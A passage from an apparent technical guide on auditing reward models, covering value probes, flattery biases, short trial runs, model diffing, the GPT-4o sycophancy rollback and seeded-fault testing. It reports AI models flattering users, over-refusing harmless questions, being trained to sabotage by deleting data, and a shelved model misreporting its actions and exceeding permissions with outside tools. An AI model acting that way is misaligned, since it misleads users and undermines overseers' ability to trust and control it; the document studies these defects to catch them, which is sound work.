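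Christian and colleagues suggest that these names appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that labellers rejected. A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning the groups even when they are relevant. The comparison with people is rough, because the site's visitors aren't a representative sample and see pictures alongside the names. A developer could follow up by scoring ordinary full-length answers that mention a group, then swapping in the names of other groups where the answer stays equally true. The average difference in score should be zero.

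### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was a quirk of two models or held more widely. It used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friendship"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

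They asked 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst. Each set combined three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of requesting a single word. Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored the words as answers.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The contrast was sharper among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models and none for the Gemma-based models.

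The evidence for the other values is more mixed. The difference between families on care reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best, as a real difference in values should. On authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a judgement about what is good.

Public reward models also differ in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion was widest early on, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove it.

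Even that figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on 106,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either of the others. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model. The underlying language models already show the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words. A team that changes its base model should therefore repeat its value probes, even if the preference data stays the same.

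### Whose opinions score highest?

Survey questions can also serve as probes. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score each answer option for 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle then used a softmax function to turn the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Alignment is 1 if the two sets of percentages match and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

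The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were furthest from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly helped, and the models mostly matched the group better without the instruction.

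Part of this pattern may come from the softmax step. Suppose a group splits 40, 35 and 25 percent over three ordered options. A reward model that scores them 0.1, 0 and −0.1 gets percentages of 37, 33 and 30 and an alignment of 0.96. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 would give 87, 12 and 2 percent and an alignment of only 0.65. A reward model whose scores are close together will therefore appear aligned with any divided group. If people with extreme views are less divided, they would rank low for every such model, whichever opinions it scored highest. Checking which option scores highest, and by how much, would avoid this problem.

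Elle also tested whether the reward models favoured stereotypes, using two public datasets that label the stereotyped answer. On one dataset, two models chose stereotyped sentences more often than the alternatives, while three others showed little preference.

### Biases in five strong reward models

Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, which makes it easier to justify how a reward model should score the responses. A right answer should score higher than a wrong one regardless of length or tone, and a wrong answer should score higher if it expresses doubt. They tested five reward models, an older DeBERTa model and four near the top of RewardBench 2.

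| Trait | What the probe changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The right answer has about 170 or 480 words | The older model favours long answers; several newer ones penalise them |
| Overconfidence | The answer starts with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy falls by 22.6 percent on average when the right answer hedges |
| Agreement | The user suggests a wrong answer | The models side with the user on 24 to 63 percent of questions |
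| Answer order | The right option moves up or down the list | Results vary by 2 to 28 percent with position |
| Style | How typical the text is of a given language model | Correlation with the score is about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

A probe should look for errors in both directions, as the result on length shows. The makers of the newer models curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and several of these models now score a short wrong answer above a long right one too often.

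Agreement with wrong suggestions should be compared with agreement with right ones, to distinguish flattery from general sensitivity to the prompt. Fein and colleagues included only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing. The older model agreed with wrong suggestions 63 percent of the time. But it agreed with right suggestions only 60 percent of the time, so any change to the prompt seems to have made it less accurate. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI showed flattery more clearly, agreeing with 99.6 percent of right suggestions and 58 percent of wrong ones.

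Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and order by removing a simple pattern from the model's internal activity. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

### What preference training strengthens

A probe can also compare a reward model before and after it learns from a dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with two OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which had trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response in that dataset for 19 features. The dataset was supposed to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the other labelled features stayed the same, which the paper calls the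 feature imprint.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores covered a range of about 14 points, so the figures are roughly comparable. The method works on existing responses without rewriting them. But it can't separate the effect of a feature from that of something unlabelled that tends to occur with it, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

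They also report 26 percent "alignment resistance", the share of HH-RLHF pairs in which the trained model still scored the rejected response higher. Wrong labels could explain much of this, although the term suggests stubborn values. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response in about 27 percent of pairs. Among these, they matched the human choice 86 percent of the time if the reward model had agreed with that choice both before and after training, but only 34 percent of the time if it had disagreed both times. The people who relabelled HH-RLHF pairs for Yeh and colleagues likewise preferred the rejected response in a quarter of them.

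### Do single words predict scores on full answers?

Reward models learn from whole responses, so a single token is very unusual input. Many also score common words higher than rare ones, so differences between words don't always reflect values. Christian and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 study that using one-word answers limits what their results can show. Scoring every longer answer is impossible, so they used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the score.

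Its results resembled the one-word rankings. The highest-scoring answers about the greatest thing included short strings built around "LIFE" and "LOVE", and code fragments again scored lowest. In the 2026 sequel, Christian and colleagues cite these searches as preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text, and add that their own results held across all 54 wordings.

This reply is only partly convincing. Many of the strings are ungrammatical, and a policy would hardly ever write them. The 54 wordings are all versions of nearly the same question, and all call for a one-word answer. Neither study tests whether a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" also prefers advice that puts independence before family. A developer could check this with 50 requests for advice, each paired with two full answers that are equally good but put different values first. If reward models that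 rank the words differently don't differ on the advice, the word ranking is weak evidence of how they will train a policy.

### Does the policy learn what the probe finds?

In theory, a small bias can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. If the starting model flatters in 1 percent of its answers, the flattery bonus of 0.4 raises that to 1.5 percent in the optimal policy at β = 1 and to 36 percent at β = 0.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the formula for the optimal policy to trace how a shift in labellers' judgement could reach the trained model, and concludes that the size of the effect in real systems still has to be measured.

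*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) found a much weaker bias in the trained policy than in the reward model. Its preference data rewarded a distinctive behaviour whenever a certain trigger appeared in a document. On two datasets, the reward model's bias towards that behaviour measured 0.48 and 0.53, while the policy's measured about 0.08 and 0.12, or only 17 to 23 percent as much. The experiment tested a planted behaviour in one set-up, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

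A probe result can also fail to predict how a policy will change, because a bias it reveals may affect the policy only after someone tries to correct a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models from the table above, which favours confident answers. Without a length penalty, training didn't make the policy more confident. With a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

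Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another trait or overcorrected it. This holds even if the true reward of every response in the set is known, because training moves the policy towards responses that the set may not represent. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and found that none came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

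They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, by best-of-N sampling or training, and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. Best-of-N takes little enough compute to use before a full training run. If 5 percent of random responses flatter the user but 20 percent of the best-of-64 responses do, the bias affects what the reward model selects from realistic text. A rise in a trait the correction didn't target would be a warning of the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found.

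### Who sets the target?

The choice of target can decide whether a reward model passes. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery about as often as people did, so they match a target based on human preference. They would fail if the target were a company's guidelines that forbid flattery. The guidelines are the better standard for finding a defect, because they record what the makers intended. Asking people which response they prefer can repeat the labelling mistake that the probe was meant to find.

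For many values, nobody has written down what a reward model should prefer. Elle says that the opinion questions have no correct answers and presents the results as exploration. Christian and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that the ideal behaviour is unclear for a model that combines many people's preferences. Their later comparison is informative even without a target, because two reward models trained on identical preferences shouldn't differ in their values. Developers who find such a difference still have to decide which ranking they want, if either.

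Probes also depend on what someone thought to ask. Testing for the five traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* wouldn't have exposed a reward for goblins or triple spaces. Exhaustive token search can find answers nobody would have thought to test, such as "sonder", but a person still has to choose the question. A reward model could rank every answer to a question about the greatest thing sensibly and still favour deference to authority when a user asks whether to report an employer. Developers can draw new questions from user complaints and from patterns that readers find in extreme samples, then reuse each question to probe later reward models.

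## What does comparing checkpoints from small runs add?

Before the full run, developers can train a model briefly against the reward and compare it with the model they started from. This may reveal defects that appear only in the new responses training produces, which probes and sample reading miss because they test the reward on existing responses. A trick may be too rare in the starting model to find in a sample. Several changes to the reward may each be harmless but do damage together. A habit can also spread to prompts where the reward never applied, as the goblins did when they appeared in ChatGPT's replies to users who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality.

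### Best-of-N as a trial run

The quickest trial is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The developer compares the winning responses with ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the winning responses and the starting model's outputs measures the strength of the trial and has a simple formula.

Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. Keeping the best of N makes that response N·u^(N−1) times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, or log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). Among the winners, log u averages −1/N, so

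distance = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical winner is about 24 times as probable as under the starting model. The formula assumes no two responses tie, and ties make the distance smaller.

| N | Distance (nats) | Responses needed for 200 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 800 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 12,800 |
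| 256 | 4.55 | 51,200 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 204,800 |

Best-of-N sampling would need an N of about 1.3 billion to match a training run that ends 20 nats from its start, so best-of-64 imitates only the early part of such a run. Even at the same distance, best-of-N and reinforcement learning may behave differently, and Gao and colleagues needed a different formula for each.

The 12,800 responses for N = 64 also give results for smaller N, because the developer can split each set of 64 into four groups of 16 or sixteen groups of four. Suppose 5 percent of all responses contain an apology, and the share among winners is 8 percent at N = 4, 13 percent at N = 16 and 20 percent at N = 64. The 20 percent figure has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too small to explain the rise. The share shows no sign of levelling off, so training would probably increase it further.

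### A short training run

Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, so it can't show a habit spreading from one kind of prompt to another. Seeing that requires some training, either of a small model or of the real model on a slice of the data. A small model can be trained for more steps with the same compute, but it may have different weaknesses, and a different base model can have different values. The real model has the right starting point but can be trained for only a few steps. In both cases, the reward code, the weights of its components and the KL penalty should match those planned for the full run.

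Comparing the trained checkpoint with the starting model shows everything that training changed, and most of those changes are intended. If the team is replacing an older reward, a second short run with the old one is a better comparison, because differences between the two runs come from the new reward or from chance. Repeating each run with another random seed gives an idea of how much of the difference is due to chance.

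Each checkpoint answers the same fixed prompts, which should include some that have nothing to do with the new reward.

| What to compare | How | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | Count refusals of harmless and harmful questions separately | The model refuses more harmless questions |
| Length | Take the median for each type of prompt | Answers grow without getting better |
| Flattery | Use prompts in which the user shows weak work or states a false belief | The later checkpoint praises or agrees more |
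| Word frequencies | Count every word per thousand responses | A word multiplies, even on unrelated prompts |
| Blind side-by-side reading | Show both answers in random order and ask which is better and why | Readers prefer the earlier checkpoint although reward rose |
| Independent reward model | Rescore the same answers | Its scores fall while the training reward rises |

The rarer a behaviour is, the more prompts a developer needs to detect a change in it. By the same calculation as for held-out accuracy, detecting a rise in refusals from 2 to 6 percent takes about 370 harmless questions per checkpoint. If "goblin" had initially appeared in one of every 2,000 responses, detecting its 175 percent rise would have taken about 19,000 responses from each model, even if the developer already knew which word to count. A script can easily count words in that many responses, which are too many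 for a person to read.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

A developer with access to both models' probabilities can compare them without sampling any text, using the inversion behind DPO. If training has moved a model from probabilities p to probabilities q, then q would be the optimal policy for the reward log q − log p, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Ranking every token by this implied reward shows what the training favoured in practice, which may differ from what its designers intended.

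Christian and colleagues tried this in their 2026 study and ran into a problem with junk. A token that neither model would ever write can have an enormous log-ratio, because dividing one tiny number by another gives unstable results. Their solution, the mixture-weighted log-ratio, multiplies the difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

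The table applies this to four invented tokens. Its last column uses an alternative that Christian and colleagues also tested, which raises any log-probability below −10 to −10 before subtracting.

| Token | p | q | Plain log-ratio | Mixture-weighted | With the floor at −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junk fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | about 0 | 0 |
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
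| "The" | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| "Goblin" | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 4.6 | 0.002 | 3.1 |

To test the measures on a known change, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 360 examples in which the answer to a question like "What is the best thing ever?" was one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The altered model then answered each of nine held-out questions with one of these words. They used eight measures to compare the original and altered models. Four of them, including the mixture-weighted score and the one with the floor, put all ten words in the top ten. When the questions lacked the chat format used in training, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a version weighted only by the altered model's probabilities. Christian and colleagues chose the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

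This test was easy because fifty passes over ten words change a model far more than a short reinforcement learning run would. The method also examines only the first token of an answer to one question at a time. The mixture-weighted score has a further weakness for trial runs in particular. In the table, it ranks "goblin", which has become a hundred times as likely, below a common word whose probability has hardly changed. The version with the floor ranks "goblin" first, so it seems better suited to catching a habit early.

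### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a defective reward went undetected in a full set of tests on a finished model. OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments separately, combining the good ones into a single model and evaluating the result. The April candidate included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

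One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards flattery larger. In some cases, the memory feature also made flattery worse.

The candidate did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch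 the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

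### Why the parts looked fine

Changes that are each good can add up to a bad one. Suppose the old reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, and three changes shift this by +0.15, +0.10 and +0.10. The new reward then adds 0.05 points to the flattering answer.

| Reward | Net effect of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old reward | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| With the first change only | −0.15 | 2.4% |
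| With the second or third change only | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| With all three | +0.05 | 15.5% |

The last column gives the optimal policy at β = 0.1 for a starting model that flatters in 10 percent of its answers. Each change alone still leaves a model that flatters much less than the starting one, and only the combination produces one that flatters more. Testing the components separately can't reveal this, but a best-of-64 trial with the complete reward might.

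Testing the combined model isn't enough if the tests don't measure the defect. OpenAI did test the combined model, but those tests had no measure of flattery. The user trial couldn't replace one because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward, so a model trained to please users in the moment was bound to look good. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness when the test labels share the training labels' bias.

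Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the button presses and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards always raises the simplest one. That is too strong as a general rule because the weights also matter, but a short run can test it for a particular reward. The developer records each component separately and checks which ones rise. If the thumbs-up score rises while the main score stays flat, that would be a reason to stop and read the answers.

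### Who can stop a run?

The 2019 sign reversal went unnoticed because nobody was watching the model train. In 2025, people were watching and some had doubts, but no rule set how much those doubts should count in the decision. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and argues that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good, and to adding flattery tests to its launch process.

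Giving every tester a veto would stop too many runs. Lambert notes that new models often feel odd, and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them. A less disruptive rule would be to pause the run after an objection until someone has measured what the tester objected to. After a complaint about tone, a team could write 100 prompts in which users describe a bad plan or a grievance, and compare the old and new models' replies blind, which takes a day or two. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged flattery, so there would have been no dispute about which replies were better.

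The rule is easier to follow with a trial run than with a launch candidate, because stopping a trial wastes little compute and no release date depends on it.

### Rescoring with a reward model that played no part in training

The training reward is a poor measure of a trained checkpoint because training directly raises it. A different reward model that the policy has never trained against can show when the training reward rose but the policy did not improve.

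Lee, Cho and Park found a defect this way in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). Their method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to balance several goals according to an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A separate reward model scores each goal. After training the model on HH-RLHF prompts, they rescored the existing answers with reward models they hadn't used in training.

When the instruction put most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but the independent one gave them bad scores. Lee and colleagues describe the score as changing sign, which means little by itself because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. As the weight on harmlessness increased through the upper half of its range, the independent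 scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness got worse, which is stronger evidence of a defect. The defect affected every training method they compared, so it came from the reward and not from MAESTRO.

The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful, because refusing is the right response there. A team that tested only on harmful prompts would have missed it.

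Checking how much the two training rewards conflicted wouldn't have helped either. On both datasets, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked only 26 percent of pairs of the starting model's answers in the same order, and much of the conflict on BeaverTails was legitimate.

Rewards-in-Context, one of the other methods, fine-tunes a model on examples labelled with their reward scores and then specifies high scores in the prompt. It did far worse when rescored with the independent reward models, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to score well on the particular reward models used in training.

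When two reward models disagree, at least one is wrong. To find out which, someone has to read the answers on which they differ most, and this is quick for the yogurt question. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two reward models trained on the same preference data may share a defect. The second model should be trained on different data and preferably built on a different base model. It also has to be kept out of the training reward. If a team adds it to the reward after finding a problem, the next trial needs a new model for comparison.

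### Automated comparison

Counting refusals or words works for changes that someone has thought to count. Several newer tools look for differences without a list.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups prompts by topic and has both models answer them. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes a hypothesis about how the second model differs from the first. Another language model then reads new answers and uses the hypothesis to guess which model wrote each one. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the guesses are better than chance, with a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent.

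To test whether this method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though all the prompts were about other personas. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups were enough to reveal the persona.

They also found side effects in a Llama model after a fact-editing technique had changed ten of its stored facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. On unrelated prompts, the edited model's responses drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and were more likely to justify harm. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to generate and test, so the 200 they used per model comparison would cost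 around $18.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the method. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses about how the models differed held up on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked the models to complete sentences about people and other named subjects. The altered model often left these sentences incomplete or got facts wrong.

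Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding how models differ, using 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists differences between paired answers and groups them. The other counts how often each feature of a sparse autoencoder is active. The two methods performed about equally well, although the language model described behaviour ("uses tables to present organized and structured information") where the autoencoder method identified characters (more pipes and hyphens).

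Both approaches detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Only the language-model approach detected that the fine-tuning had also cut the average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. A few lines of code would have found that too, so simple counts are worth running first.

Neither approach found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the prompts used, and few of those prompts gave it a reason to. Both approaches instead found that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the training.

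These experiments compared models that differed in their instructions, fine-tuning or editing. None used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run with a faulty reward, where early changes may be much smaller than a switch to a new persona. Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. OpenAI's goblin investigation started from a known pair of words, and the company built its own tools for auditing behaviour afterwards.

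### What a small run can miss

A short run can miss a defect whose effects grow slowly. Suppose a trick that exploits the defect occurs in one of 100,000 responses, and training doubles its odds every 50 steps. After 300 steps, it occurs in 0.06 percent of responses, and a sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of containing no examples of it. After 1,000 steps, it occurs in 91 percent of responses.

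The responses generated during training are a much larger sample. If each step used 512 responses, the trial would have produced about 154,000, and around 23 of them would have contained the trick. Training was reinforcing the trick, so many of the 23 should be near the top when the developer sorts responses to the same prompt by reward. Searching for words or phrases that become steadily more common from one checkpoint to the next would also help, even if they are still rare.

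Model size is harder to correct for. A small policy may be unable to find an exploit that a large one finds immediately, such as a subtle way to fool a code test. A small run can also show the right direction of a change but the wrong size. When Christian and colleagues compared one Llama model with three sizes of Gemma, the mixture-weighted score for "Freedom" was 0.50 against the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 0.83 against the 9-billion one and 1.29 against the 27-billion one. These were separate models rather than stages of a training run, but the results suggest that an effect that is small in a small model may be larger in a bigger one. Finding no defect in a small run is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

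Only the full candidate shows all the effects of training, and by then the compute has been used. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

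Comparing the candidate with its predecessor worked, and this time OpenAI acted on the result before any user was affected. But a small run could have given an earlier warning only if it had included the right tasks. A model can't misreport its actions or exceed its permissions in a short chat without tools, so a team that trains agents needs to include some long tasks with tools in its small runs, even though these are the slowest and most expensive to run.

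## How can the checks themselves be tested?

When every check passes, either the pipeline is sound or the checks are too weak to find its defects. A team can find out which by breaking a copy of the pipeline on purpose and seeing whether the checks catch the fault, which is called seeded-fault testing. Researchers have tested single measures this way: Wu swapped labels, and Christian and colleagues taught a small model ten words about authority. The same approach works for a whole set of checks.

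### One known fault at a time

1. Take a version of the pipeline that seems sound, run every check on it and save the results.
2. Put one fault into a copy, for example by changing a minus to a plus or swapping two weights.
3. Run every check on the copy with the same random seeds and pass marks.
4. Record a catch if a check that passed on the sound version now fails.
5. Repeat with other faults, and with milder and more severe versions of each.
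6. Make some copies with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable, and record any new failure as a false alarm.

Some changes made to test a check look like faults but have no effect on training. For example, doubling every reward changes nothing under GRPO without a KL penalty, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. A reward model altered only in this way belongs with the harmless test cases. Otherwise, a check that passes it will be wrongly counted as having missed a fault.

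If a check relies on a person reading samples, the reader must not know which copies are faulty. Anthropic set up a similar blind test for its audits of finished models. An auditor had to sort five models, three of which had learned sabotage such as deleting data and two of which were benign. The reader should also have to name the fault, since a vague sense that something is off may not stop a training run, as the GPT-4o update showed.

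### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether its checks would detect a script that cuts off the ends of some responses before scoring. It makes 10 faulty copies of its data at each of three severities, cutting short different responses in each copy, and 20 copies with harmless changes.

| Responses cut short | Copies | Alarms | Rate | 95% interval |
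| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6 to 51% |
| 5% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40 to 89% |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 72 to 100% |
| None (harmless change) | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1 to 24% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of copies and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

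For seven catches out of ten, this gives a lower limit of 40 percent and an upper limit of 89 percent. Even with a perfect record, the team would need 35 catches before the lower limit reached 90 percent.

The checks caught 19 of 30 faults (63 percent) across all three severities, but this rate depends on how many faults of each severity were included. If all 30 copies had been as mildly faulty as the first ten, the checks would probably have caught closer to 20 percent. A catch rate is therefore only useful alongside a list of the faults and their severities.

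A check's false alarm rate affects whether people take its alarms seriously. If 10 of every 100 code changes contain a fault, a check that catches 63 percent of faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other changes will raise about six real alarms and four or five false ones. A team that finds four in ten alarms to be false may start ignoring them.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers have long used a version of this method called mutation testing. A tool makes one small change to the code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests. If no test fails, the tests have a gap. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces the reasoning to two assumptions from 1978. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes are small. The other is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also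 catch most complicated ones.

*DeepMutation* (2018) brought the method to neural networks, planting faults such as wrong labels, missing data and deleted layers to judge the quality of a model's test data. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) planted faults on a much larger scale, applying 27 kinds to 59 programs. It published measurements from 9,845 faulty training runs and 4,382 correct ones, which others can use to test fault-detection methods.

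Planted faults only partly resemble real ones. Ahmed and colleagues compared planted faults with 86 real faults in deep-learning programs and data. For most kinds of fault planted before training, an input that exposed the planted fault had a 50 to 60 percent chance of exposing the real one too. The inputs that exposed both faults were typically only 15 to 25 percent of those that exposed either. For example, if a planted fault causes errors on 100 inputs, a real fault causes errors on 200, and 50 inputs are in both groups, the first figure is 50/100, or 50 percent, and the second is 50/250, or 20 percent. The resemblance was weaker for faults in the data than for faults in the code, so planted faults are likely to be less useful for testing checks on preference data.

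### Planted bugs and real bugs

Gwardys (2026) provides the most careful test of checks made before training. The tool tested, *torchtest2*, runs 18 checks on a neural network and a single batch of data, usually in about a second. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug, such as a layer that is never used, in 191 models not used to develop the tool. It caught 78 percent of the 2,561 faulty versions (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 80). The popular check that a model can memorize one batch caught 22 percent.

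An older set of checks raised alarms on 64 percent of the faulty models, but also on 45 of the 191 healthy ones. When Gwardys compared each faulty model with its healthy original and counted only the alarms raised on the faulty one, the checks' catch rate fell to 40 percent.

Alarms on models presumed healthy also need investigation. torchtest2 failed 14 of the 191 such models, and eight of those findings were correct, including some about language models that did not skip padding when instructed to. In an earlier round, the tool found a bug in a published image classifier, whose predictions for one image depended on the other images in the batch.

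Gwardys wrote 20 small programs with typical bugs, and the tool flagged all 20. But two collections of real bugs assembled by other people contained 27 silent ones, and only six were of a kind the tool could detect. Gwardys reproduced five of those six, and the tool flagged all five. Most of the other 21 were in code around the model, such as data loading, the training loop and communication between processors. Gwardys acknowledges that choosing one's own test bugs introduces bias. A team can reduce it by having someone who didn't write the checks choose the faults.

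### Why existing tests miss bugs

Two studies of widely used libraries suggest which bugs to plant when testing the checks. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes and 7,748 test functions in Transformers and vLLM, two libraries for running language models. Existing tests caught only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs when they were introduced. This 6 percent understates how well the tests work, because bugs that tests catch before the code is merged usually never need a separate fix.

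They then ran the tests on 139 of the bugs to find out why.

| Why the tests missed the bug | Share | What it could look like in a reward pipeline (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test ran the faulty function | 32% | Nobody tests the length penalty |
| Tests ran the function, but not under the conditions that trigger the bug | 42% | All the test responses are too short for the penalty to apply |
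| Tests ran the faulty code but didn't check the result well enough | 26% | A test confirms that the penalty is a number, but not that it is negative |

In one real example of the last kind, resizing a model's vocabulary replaced a component with a similar one that lacked a scaling step. The test checked the new component's shape, which was correct, so it didn't catch the missing step. A shape check would also miss a reward with a reversed sign.

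A test can also take its expected result from a flawed source. About a fifth of vLLM's tests compare outputs between implementations, and they often use Transformers as the reference. If Transformers is wrong, vLLM can copy the error and still pass.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 bugs in three systems that spread the training of large models over many processors. Developers fixed 48 percent by changing no more than ten lines, so small seeded faults are realistic in size. But another 20 percent needed changes to more than 50 lines, and a test that seeds only one-line faults gives little evidence that the checks would catch those. Nearly every type of cause could produce any of the common symptoms, and some bugs were expensive to reproduce because they needed so much hardware. A team should therefore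 run some of its seeded-fault tests on the multi-processor set-up it will use for training.

### Learning the rules from correct runs

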